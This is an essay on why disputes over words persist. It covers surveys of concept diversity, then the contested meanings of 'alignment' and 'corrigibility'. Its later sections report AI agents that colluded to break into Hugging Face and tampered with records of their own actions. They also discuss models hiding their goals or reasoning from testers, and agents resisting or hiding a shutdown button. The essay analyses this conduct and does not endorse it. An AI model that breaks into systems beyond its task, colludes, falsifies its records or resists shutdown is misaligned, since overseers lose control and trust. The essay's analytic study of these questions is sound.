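The four explanations of a lasting dispute lead us to expect different results from these tests:

- If the disputed statement is indeterminate, the parties agree about everything once we ban the word, as long as they have enough other words to describe the case. When we ask what they meant, we find that nothing they had said or thought settles it, and studying the thing itself more closely doesn't help. On Williamson's view we should expect the same results, although there is a hidden answer.
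- If the word is ambiguous, the parties also agree once we ban it. When we separate the meanings, each can accept that the other's statement is true in the sense intended.
- If the question is open, the parties can usually restate their disagreement without the word and say what sort of evidence would help. They may define the word differently and still share a subject, provided that the things they apply it to have a common nature.
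- If the parties disagree about values, they can agree about all the ordinary facts and still disagree about what somebody should do or what deserves praise. If we make sure that nothing depends on the word, they carry on the argument in other terms.

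## Surveys and experiments on whether people share a concept

Chalmers's method of banning a word works on one dispute at a time and needs two people willing to follow it. Psychologists can instead ask hundreds of people how they understand a word, even if those people have never argued about it.

Legal decisions sometimes depend on whether people share a concept. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. The Court assumed that most people share an ordinary meaning. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such shared meanings and found surprisingly few.

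### Penguins and presidents

In one study, 1,799 people in the United States answered questions through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Half of them answered questions about ten animals, and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person was assigned one of the ten and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine. Someone assigned the finch, for instance, chose whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to it, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Participants saw every pair twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

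A statistical model then sorted the ninety or so people who had judged each word into groups with similar answers. More groups always fit the answers better, up to the point where each person has their own group, so the model added a group only if it improved the fit enough. The model also allowed for people sometimes contradicting themselves, so that a few careless answers wouldn't count as a new concept.

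The model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance of two randomly chosen people being in the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

To estimate how many groups there are in the whole population, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology. If many of the species an ecologist catches in a forest turn up only once, there are probably others she hasn't caught. In its basic form, the method adds about a²/(2b) to the number of species found, where a is the number of species that turned up once and b the number that turned up twice. If the model found 10 groups, four with one member and two with two members, the method would add 4, for an estimate of 14. With a refined version of the method, the estimates ran from about 5 to 50 groups for each word.

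A second experiment used a different task. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" about two animals or two politicians each. The number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. (They may have disagreed about the word "graceful" rather than about seals, as the researchers admit.)

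The paper reports an average agreement between people of 50%, and as little as 33% for some words. The 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement, because on a question with two possible answers, two people picked at random agree at least half the time on average, even if opinion is evenly split. This makes the agreement figure hard to interpret, but the grouping doesn't depend on it.

A larger problem is that Marti and colleagues call each group a different concept, and suggest that such differences help explain why people talk past one another in politics. If one person thinks Abraham Lincoln was more like Barack Obama and another thinks he was more like Ronald Reagan, they have different opinions about the same man and can argue about him without talking past each other. Yet the politicians' names produced more groups than the animal words did. The groups for the animal words may not reflect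 different concepts either, because nobody in these experiments had to say which birds are penguins. Two people could agree about that in every case, even if one compares animals by size and the other by where they live.

As Kripke and Putnam argued, people can believe different things about something and still be talking about the same thing. The experiments show that people associate different things with the same word, which isn't enough to show that they apply it to different things. That inference is safer for a word like "weed", because weeds have no common nature to keep people on the same subject.

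### Expecting others to agree

People were also poor at guessing how many others would agree with them. On most questions they expected about two thirds to agree, whatever the true figure was. They guessed higher only when more than about 80% actually agreed. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority.

Marti and colleagues call this a strong bias, but some of it may be reasonable. Suppose you know nothing about how other people will answer, so you treat every possible split of opinion as equally likely. Your own answer is then a sample of one, and it is more likely to be the common answer than the rare one. By Laplace's rule of succession, the expected share of other people who agree with you is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. So someone with no bias could guess two thirds every time, and her guess would be much too high whenever her answer was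 unusual.

On either explanation, people had little idea which of their answers were unusual. This would help disputes like the one between the cook and the botanist persist, because someone who expects others to understand a word as he does has no reason to ask what they mean by it.

### What biologists mean by "gene"

Even scientists may not share the concepts behind their technical terms. Philosophers and historians of biology have argued that biologists in different fields think of genes differently. For example, one biologist might use "gene" for whatever accounts for an inherited difference in, say, eye colour, and another for a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a particular protein.

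In *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) tested such claims with a questionnaire for biologists at the University of Sydney. They ran the study in 1999 and 2000, according to the University of Pittsburgh. A draft of the questionnaire, *Representing the role of genes in development* (Stotz, 1999), asks for each respondent's field and training. On several questions, respondents first mark every answer they agree with, then choose the one they think is best.

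It helps to ask respondents both which answer is best and which answers are acceptable. Two biologists who choose different "best" answers may each have marked the other's as acceptable, in which case they differ in emphasis and probably wouldn't argue for long. If each rejects the other's answer, they are more likely to misunderstand one another or to have a real disagreement.

Stotz and colleagues found only "tentative support" for some of the hypotheses about differences between fields. They surveyed one university, a quarter of a century ago. A biologist may also use a word expertly but describe its meaning badly. In *Genes*, two of the researchers, Stotz and Griffiths, explain that they wanted to map how the concept of a gene varies, what causes the variation and how it affects research, rather than find the correct definition.

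Such a map can help explain a dispute. If people's answers depend on their field, the word has probably acquired different meanings in different fields, as "fruit" did in cooking and botany. If people in the same laboratory disagree just as much, differences between fields can't explain the dispute, and the word may leave some cases undecided.

Training also affects how people use everyday words. A 2020 study by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, cited by Marti and colleagues, found that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* compares chemists with laypeople. The chemists' answers partly supported the idea that people who learn water's chemical formula come to regard H₂O as its essence, while earlier results with laypeople contradicted it. This difference is compatible with Putnam's view that laypeople can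 leave such matters to experts, but it means that a survey of experts may be a poor guide to what everyone else has in mind, and vice versa.

### Scientists and true scientists

One person may also have two standards for the same word. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that words such as "scientist", "artist", "friend" and "mother" express dual character concepts, which have both a descriptive criterion and an evaluative one. For "scientist", the descriptive criterion is running experiments, analysing data and writing papers. The evaluative criterion is pursuing empirical knowledge, the value these activities normally serve. Someone can meet either criterion without the other.

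In one experiment, people read about George, who runs studies and analyses data for a company but doesn't care at all about finding the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. Other cases involved a pharmacist who cares only about her pay, and a striped zoo animal that turns out to have donkey DNA. The table gives the average pattern for each kind of word, as described in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett 2023).

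| Kind of word | Example | "There is a sense in which it is one" | "It is not truly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual character | Scientist | Slight agreement | Slight agreement |
| Ordinary role or object | Pharmacist | Agreement | Disagreement |
| Natural kind | Zebra | Disagreement | Agreement |

In another experiment, people judged how natural certain phrases sounded. "That is a good welder" sounds fine and "That is a true welder" sounds odd, but "a good artist" and "a true artist" both sound fine.

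Later work made the contrast with natural kinds less sharp. In 2020 Kevin Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people about the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, which Putnam thought plainly wasn't water. Participants tended to accept both that the liquid is water in a sense and that ultimately it isn't truly water.

### Contested concepts

Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, proposes that Gallie's contested concepts have the same structure as dual character concepts. Gallie's examples include art, Christianity and, later, science, and psychologists have counted "art", "Christian" and "scientist" as dual character concepts. People also argue about both kinds of concept in similar terms. Someone can accept that a country is a democracy in the ordinary sense, because it holds elections, and still deny that it is a true democracy. In Gallie's imaginary sport, supporters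 may still regard their own team as "the true champions" even when another team has more followers.

If this is right, people could disagree in two ways about whether a country is a democracy. In the first, one person has elections in mind and the other has the ideal that elections are supposed to serve. They can stop arguing once someone points this out, provided they both recognise the two standards. In the second, both have the ideal in mind but disagree about what it requires, perhaps because one cares most about majority rule and the other about equal access to office. Pointing out the two standards doesn't help with this kind of dispute, which is the kind Gallie was interested in.

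Pennanen sees a difficulty with this proposal. The shared value is supposed to explain why people group certain features under one word. If they disagree about the value itself, it is less clear that they still share a concept, and they may just mean different things by the word. The proposal also implies only that people argue *as if* there were a single ideal of democracy to get right, not that there is one. Pennanen ran no experiments, so the evidence for the proposal comes from studies of simpler words and from how Gallie described his examples.

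Jonathan Phillips and David Plunkett doubt that dual character concepts exist. In one study, they gave 100 people new stories about ordinary words that were supposed to have a single criterion, such as "table of contents" and "second cousin". In one story, a translator who reads Chinese poorly writes a table of contents with the wrong titles, order and page numbers. Over all the new stories, people gave an average of 55 out of 100 to the statement that there is a sense in which the thing counts, and 62 to the statement that it doesn't truly count. So even these words, as a group, could produce the double answer.

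In a second study, also with 100 people, Phillips and Plunkett used stories that eliminated the double answer for words on the dual character list. One story was about a soldier on deployment who picks fights and has a poor sense of direction. People agreed that there is a sense in which such a person is a soldier, and rejected the claim that he isn't one. Phillips and Plunkett concede that the stories may have targeted the wrong value, and that a soldier who lacked courage might have produced the double answer.

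Phillips and Plunkett's third study avoids the objection by keeping the original stories and changing only who is talking. One story is about Greg, who makes fashionable paintings purely for money. In one version, a group of artists gossip about whether he counts as an artist. In another, some tax lawyers need to know which of them should take him as a client. Phillips and Plunkett report that the setting can change whether people give the double answer. They also say that most of the supposedly dual character words don't produce the double answer when taken one at a time, which the original averages hid.

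They suggest that speakers adjust the meanings of many words to suit their purpose, and that no special kind of concept is needed. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, argues instead that these words are polysemous, partly because French and Spanish mark the difference between the two uses. If Keiser is right, an argument about George could be like the one about the tomato. The original experiments don't show which account is right, because people might rate the two statements the same way whichever one is true.

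If Phillips and Plunkett are right, Pennanen's proposal would lose some of its support, but there would still be two disputes about democracy. We can separate them by asking the people disagreeing whether they mean the institutions or the ideal, without knowing how the mind stores the concept.

### What answers to a survey leave open

Surveys are good evidence that speakers differ, and sometimes that they don't realise it or that they differ by field. They are much weaker evidence about whether a question has an answer. A survey of chemists in 1750 might have found deep disagreement about whether water is an element, even though the question had an answer. Agreement can mislead too, as it did when most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false.

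Asking people directly whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value doesn't avoid the problem. Even if every respondent were a set theorist, a majority for "indeterminate" would support that answer only as well as the respondents' reasons do.

A survey could be more informative if it asked follow-up questions after people classified cases. For instance, a survey on whether AI researchers share a concept of alignment could describe a system that behaves acceptably on every input but has an objective its developers didn't intend. Researchers would say whether the system is aligned and guess how many colleagues agree with them. They would then read the other side's definition and say whether the other side's verdict is correct under that definition. If nearly everyone said yes, the disagreement over this case would probably be verbal. If they said no, the survey could ask what further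 fact about the system would change their minds.

But researchers couldn't use even a perfect survey of this kind to decide which definition to adopt. If every planetary scientist in 2006 had filled in a questionnaire about Pluto, the results would have shown how many preferred each definition of "planet". They would still have had to argue about whether roundness or a cleared orbit matters more, and for what purpose.

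## Disagreement about what alignment means

AI researchers define "alignment" in many ways. Some call a system aligned if it does what its developers intend, and others if it acts on human values or avoids harming society. People explain this variety in three ways. The idea may be rough now but become exact as researchers learn more about AI. The word may have picked up several meanings. Or it may leave so much unspecified, such as whose values count, that "this system is aligned" is often neither true nor false.

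### A rough idea that could become exact

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition is about motives, not results. Suppose an assistant buys apples for her employer because she thinks he likes them, but he prefers oranges. She was trying to do what he wanted, so she counts as aligned with him. Learning more about his tastes would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An aligned system could even do great damage by mistake, for example by building another AI system that isn't aligned.

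Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. A system may not be trying to do what its training rewarded, just as most people aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible, even though evolution favoured people who had many. Christiano thought "what the operator wants" was even more of a problem than "trying". He still expected the definition to correspond to a more precise concept that marks a real division in the world, although this might not become clear until researchers had made much more progress.

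Logicians used the concept of effective calculability for years before Turing made it exact. Whether a sharper concept of alignment exists depends partly on what the world is like. Alignment researchers have illustrated this with a factory worker who has to sort invented objects called bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped, furry and slightly soft, while rubes are red, cube-shaped, smooth and hard. A few bleggs are purple and a few rubes have fur, but nearly every object clearly belongs to one group. The worker can sort them without a definition because the properties go together. If every mixture of colour, shape and texture were equally common, the objects wouldn't fall into two kinds. The worker could still put the bluer half in one bin, but knowing an object's bin wouldn't help anyone predict whether it was soft.

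Similarly, a farmer can want his new hen to be third in the pecking order only if his hens have a pecking order. If one hen pecks a second, the second pecks a third, and the third pecks the first, it makes no sense to ask which of them ranks highest.

Christiano's definition depends on two patterns of this kind. First, AI systems must behave as if they have fairly stable goals in many circumstances, as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. If a system's behaviour were a collection of unrelated habits, "What is it trying to do?" might have no answer. Second, people's wishes must fit together well enough for there to be something the operator wants. Studying the word "alignment" or counting the years people have argued about it can't show whether these patterns exist.

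Some of the argument over Christiano's definition was about priorities. Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected that it left out problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI. People who defined alignment narrowly and considered it the most urgent problem would seem to be ranking these other problems lower. Christiano had written that he liked the narrow definition partly because the problems it left out were less urgent. He took this back and agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, though he still wanted separate names for separate problems.

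This looks like what Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. Dai and Christiano understood each other's definitions. Even without relying on the word "alignment", they disagreed about how serious the risk was that AI would corrupt people's values. A more exact account of "trying" wouldn't have helped them resolve that disagreement.

### One word for several aims

Definitions of alignment have multiplied since 2018. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that the term is now polysemous. They point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what should be aligned and with what. They describe three ideals that correspond to different answers.

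| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future AI systems that are more capable than people | Goals that wouldn't lead the systems to take over |

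A chatbot that makes up a reference falls short of task reliability. A face recognition system that the police use even though it misidentifies people with dark skin falls short of social judiciousness. A system that hides its real goal until nobody can stop it falls short of takeover avoidance. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover, and other researchers adopted it later. So the phrase seems to have acquired new meanings by spreading to other fields.

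Their main claim is that these ideals compete. For example, making a language model less likely to state falsehoods also makes it less likely to spread misinformation, which is good for society. But someone worried about takeover may object that a better-informed model is also better at deceiving its testers. Similarly, if a model is trained not to write down reasoning that looks bad to users, its reasoning will look better, but it may also learn to hide what it intends to do.

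Jha and colleagues infer from such conflicts that no single concept could cover all three ideals, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. This doesn't follow, because a system could be reliable, good for society and unlikely to take over, even if some ways of improving it in one respect make it worse in another. Similarly, a drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and we don't conclude that "health" has two meanings. The conflicts do show that researchers have to choose priorities, but the different answers to the two questions are better evidence that "alignment" has several meanings. If one person says that a chatbot is aligned because it follows instructions, and another says it isn't because it spreads misinformation, each can accept that the other's statement is true in the sense intended.

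Jha and colleagues also deny that disputes about alignment are only about values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible, which is a belief about facts. This is probably true of many researchers, but not all. A researcher could think a takeover quite likely and still work on present harms, because she thinks she can do more about them or feels a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

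Another objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some projects serve more than one ideal. For example, filtering training data may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, without much loss of task reliability. They also see value in having outsiders test AI models, but the testers need to know what to test for. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals, and checking a model for racial bias requires very different methods from checking whether it can copy itself to other computers. How often the ideals conflict is an empirical question. Jha and colleagues suggest measuring how often changes that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a system would need to deceive its testers. They argue that researchers have to distinguish the ideals before they can ask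 this question, and that they can't answer it with data on who cites whom.

### Aligned with whom, and judged when?

We can't say whether a system is aligned until we know with whom, just as we can't say whether a station is nearby until we know which place it should be near. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't specify whose. He would replace the question "Is it aligned?" with whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

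Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". They found no mention of whose values the system should follow in 91% of the papers. These figures are rough. Two researchers read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. If each had answered "no" for a random 79% of the papers, they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance (0.79² + 0.21²). The sample was also drawn from papers that cite four influential works, mostly on training AI with human preferences, so it may not represent all alignment research. But even if the true figure is well below 79%, many researchers are trying to align AI with something they haven't described.

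Großmann argues that the problem goes deeper than careless writing. In one of his arguments, he imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer in 2000. The system would have done what its developers wanted, and everyone might have been pleased. But if Transformers later caused great harm, people who judge alignment by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. They would also have to decide how many years to wait before judging.

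Judging by what the developers intended doesn't automatically avoid this, because "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or a result they would have approved of. After a disaster, people can always find some sense in which the developers didn't intend it. Großmann recommends following the approach courts take to negligence. A court asks whether a driver was careful given what she could have known at the time, and doesn't conclude that she was careless just because she hit someone. Similarly, we should say what a system is supposed to be aligned with before we see the results.

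This is a good argument against one way of defining alignment. But if we can avoid the problem of hindsight by fixing the target in advance, the argument doesn't show that alignment can't be well defined.

Großmann also argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target. They conflict, people often don't know what they want or what their actions will lead to, and values change. AI may help change them. Suppose a chatbot gradually persuades its users that chatbots should make their decisions for them. When it then does so, it acts in line with their current values but not with the values they had before they used it. The hard question is which values ought to count. This isn't a case of indeterminacy, because both statements can be true.

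Conflicts between people can cause real indeterminacy. Suppose three people have to decide what a chatbot should do when someone asks about mixing two medicines. It could answer in full, answer with a warning or refuse. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers a warning, then refusal, then a full answer. Carla prefers refusal, then a full answer, then a warning, because she thinks warnings give people false confidence. Two of the three prefer a full answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to refusal, and two prefer refusal to a full answer, so the majority preferences form a circle. If "aligned with the group" means doing what a majority prefers to each alternative, no behaviour is aligned, and more research on Ann, Ben and Carla will not find one.

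One response is to let people choose the target of alignment by a fair procedure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets. He thinks theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, defend a later version of this view, in which the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. They say that following human intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives an AI system too little guidance when several parties make claims on it.

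Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that we now have to define a fair process. For the three people, the choice of process can decide the result. If they vote on two options at a time, with the winner facing the third, whoever chooses the order of the votes chooses the result. If they vote first between a warning and refusal, the warning wins and then loses to the full answer. If they start with the full answer and the warning, the full answer wins and then loses to refusal. If they start with refusal and the full answer, refusal wins and then loses to the warning.

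Even if everyone accepts the process, someone still has to interpret the principles. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites evidence that when people use a set of principles to judge which of two AI responses is better, the principles often conflict or favour neither response.

These objections don't defeat Gabriel and Keeling's proposal. People who disagree about almost everything often accept the same courts and elections, and judges apply general laws to cases that nobody foresaw. But a fair process would settle what AI should be aligned with the way astronomers settled what "planet" means. It would give people a target to use without showing that "human values" had referred to that target all along.

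### A recommender that maximises clicks

Suppose the designers of a video site want its recommender system to get as many clicks as possible. The system does this very well, and many users stay up half the night watching videos. Is the recommender aligned?

By the standard of task reliability it is, because it does what its designers wanted. By the standard of social judiciousness it isn't. On Christiano's definition, it depends on who counts as the operator, and also on whether such a simple system can be said to try to do anything. The fear behind takeover avoidance hardly applies, since the recommender only chooses which videos to show. (Jha and colleagues nevertheless define misalignment under this ideal as optimising for undesirable effects in the real world, which might include users losing sleep.)

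If we ban the word "alignment", as Chalmers would suggest, everyone can agree that the designers wanted clicks and got them, but there is still plenty to disagree about.

Some of the disagreement is about what the recommender does to people. It may keep them awake, or people who can't sleep may watch more videos. The company could find out by giving a random half of its users a different recommender for three months and comparing how well the two groups sleep. Whether the recommender makes people more politically extreme also has an answer, but it would be harder to find, because users talk to one another and so each group's recommender would also affect the other group.

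People may also disagree about what future systems would do. One person thinks that a much more capable system trained to get clicks would learn to manipulate its users and prevent anyone from switching it off, while another thinks it would just get better at choosing videos. They could accept the same study of today's recommender and still disagree, because the study isn't about future systems. They could test whether more capable systems manipulate people more often, but the results might not convince either of them until a system as capable as the one they have in mind exists.

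Suppose they settle all this and agree that the recommender gives the average user an hour of fun and takes away twenty minutes of her sleep. They can still disagree about whether the company should change it. One thinks adults may stay up as late as they like, and the other thinks a company shouldn't make money from a weakness it has carefully learned to exploit. This is a dispute about values, so a better study of sleep won't end it.

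It might also help to ban the phrase "what users want". A user who clicks on another video at 2 a.m. and regrets it in the morning has a revealed preference for the video and perhaps an ideal preference for going to bed. Nobody needs to discover a further fact about which she really wanted, but the company has to decide which preference to serve.

Two people who agreed about the effects, the future and what the company should do would have little reason to care whether the recommender was "really" aligned, unless the word had practical consequences. If a law fined companies for releasing misaligned systems, the company's lawyers would argue that alignment means task reliability and its critics would argue that it means social judiciousness, just as the councillors argued about "sport" because the word was in their rules.

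### The attack on Hugging Face

People can disagree about a word's definition and still agree about clear cases. A recent event in AI seems to be a clear case of misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) treats the attack as a misalignment incident.

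Each definition above supports this verdict, but for a different reason. The agents didn't do what their developers wanted, so they failed on task reliability. They broke into another company's servers, which is bad for society, although Jha and colleagues define social judiciousness in terms of harmful trends and this was a single event. They had undesirable effects in the real world, and some tampered with the records of their own actions, which is the kind of behaviour that people worried about takeover look for.

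Applying Christiano's definition requires evidence about what the agents were trying to do. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. In reasoning quoted by Großmann, one agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This evidence also answers the worry about hindsight, because the agents had noted what their developers intended before anyone knew how the attack would turn out.

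Suppose the agents had believed that OpenAI owned the servers and that the servers were part of the test. They would still have failed by the standard of task reliability, and the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. But on Christiano's definition they might have been aligned, like the assistant who bought apples. So people can agree that the actual attack was misalignment and still disagree about this hypothetical one, which differs only in what the agents believed.

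This is also why they would want to investigate different things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. It adds that OpenAI hadn't released the information that would show whether the model knew it was doing wrong. That information is essential for applying Christiano's definition, but not for judging alignment by its effects on the world.

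Not everyone accepted the label. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that the model was doing what it had been asked to do. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Stamos is right if the agents were told to get a passing score by any means, but not if they were told to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program. METR's finding that the agents saw the attack as out of scope counts strongly against the first reading.

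Haldar's description is compatible with METR's, since a bank robbery can result from both a dishonest employee and a bad lock. Even without the word "alignment", someone who blames the system and someone who blames the agents can disagree about what would prevent another attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to be enough as agents become more capable. Events could prove this prediction wrong, whatever anyone calls the attack.

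### Solving the problem without shared values

Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". A government that adopted this policy would have to know when to let development start again. Großmann objects that no such moment will come, because alignment has to be maintained as AI systems and the society around them change.

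The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to describe what it would take to solve the problem without assuming that AI systems share our values. On his account, people will have solved it if all of the following are true:

- They have avoided a bad AI takeover, meaning one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the people who design and use AI.
- They have built superintelligent AI agents, which can plan far ahead and are vastly more capable than people in a very wide range of tasks.
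- They have access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- They can get a significant part of those benefits from some of these agents.

The conditions distinguish solving the problem from other ways of staying safe. If nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, people will have avoided the problem rather than solved it. If people build such agents, keep them confined and never use them, they will have handled the problem but lost most of the benefits.

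Carlsmith chose this definition because he thinks richer ideas of alignment are partly unclear and partly too ambitious. They suggest that we should build a system we could safely give unlimited power, which he doesn't think we need. An agent with quite different aims from ours might still do useful work, because it has no good opportunity to take over or because taking over isn't worth the risk.

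Suppose an AI agent would rather be doing something else, but people keep it under control and it designs excellent medicines for them. The agent isn't aligned by Christiano's definition, because it isn't trying to do what they want. He explicitly excluded methods such as locking an AI in a secure box, which prevent harm without changing what the AI is trying to do. By Carlsmith's definition, people may have solved the alignment problem even if none of their systems is aligned in Christiano's sense. The two definitions don't contradict each other, because Christiano's is about an agent's motives and Carlsmith's is about what people have achieved. But a regulator who checked agents' motives and a regulator who checked Carlsmith's conditions could reach opposite decisions about the same company.

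Carlsmith's definition still has borderline cases. People could disagree about how many of the benefits count as the main ones, or about whether a takeover is bad if the AI systems treat everyone well. He considers relying on a benign takeover extremely risky and would keep it as a last resort, but that judgment is about what to aim for and doesn't define exactly where a bad takeover begins. But the definition has clear cases on both sides, and it doesn't require anyone to say what human values are.

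Carlsmith does what a farmer might do on finding that his hens have no pecking order. If the farmer wanted the new hen to be third only so that she would get enough to eat, he can put out a second bowl of grain. People who wanted AI to share human values mainly because they feared a takeover can likewise try to prevent one directly, even if there turns out to be no single set of human values to share. This won't satisfy people who wanted shared values for other reasons, since the video site could deprive its users of sleep even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

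## Disagreement about what corrigibility means

Several researchers have tried to define corrigibility exactly since 2015, and the same agent can be corrigible under one of their definitions but not under another. The concept still looks easier to define than alignment, because people can explain what it means for a machine to let them switch it off without mentioning human values. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents normally have an incentive to resist. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterward.

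### The conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues described corrigibility in general and also posed a smaller problem about a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their general conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
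- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the five conditions that Soares et al. (2015) set for the button problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It shouldn't prevent people from pressing the button, and it shouldn't press it or get anyone else to. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. These conditions leave out honesty and repairing safety measures, which are both on Soares et al.'s general list of requirements for corrigibility. The general list, however, doesn't forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown.

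Even the button conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a robot scores 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down. It will give up almost 10 points' worth of work to keep people away from the button. If its designers award 15 points for a shutdown, it will press the button itself. They could award exactly 10, so that the robot doesn't care either way. This is roughly the proposal called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that wants neither to prevent the press nor to cause it, but does want to preserve the switch. But an exactly indifferent robot has no reason to give up even one point to mend a broken button.

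In another version, the agent plans as if its actions couldn't change the chance that someone presses the button. A wiki article also called *Corrigibility* warns that such an agent would use the button as an "outcome pump". For example, it could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button unless the ticket wins. If it assumes a 90% chance that nobody presses the button, it treats the ticket as having a 90% chance of winning, because the button goes unpressed only if the ticket wins. In fact the ticket will almost certainly lose, and the agent will be shut down.

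Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all their conditions. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) quotes a draft written for the online companion to the recent book by Soares and Yudkowsky, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft gives the intuitions gained from such research as the real reason they are so confident that the problem is hard. People who doubt that the continuum hypothesis (CH) has an answer draw the opposite lesson from similar failures.

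### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

Thorstad reports that the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the button problem to three conditions in 2024. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thornley proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it cares whether it shuts down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the chance to 10% by hiding the button or raise it to 90% by drawing attention to it. It will hide the button if it would rather keep running and draw attention to it if it would rather shut down, because doing so makes the outcome it prefers more likely. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering,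 not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to stop once they ask. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but he drops it when told to.

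This is a fair point about the theorem, but an agent can learn from people's objections and still refuse to stop. The wiki article describes an agent that wants to make people happy and considers only two possibilities, that an opiate makes them happiest or that a stimulant does. When people resist the opiate, it concludes that they need the stimulant, and it still won't let anyone turn it off. So Thorstad's reply works only for agents that consider the right explanations for a request, and the theorem doesn't show how many future agents will.

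Thornley's own solution is to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs but still prefer to do more in a run of a given length. Thorstad thinks such agents would sacrifice too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or 100 coins if it first presses a button that postpones the shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. An agent with no preference about length presses it half the time and averages about 50. This loss arises only where the agent could prolong its own run. Sometimes those are the cases where people most want restraint, but sometimes nobody would mind the longer run.

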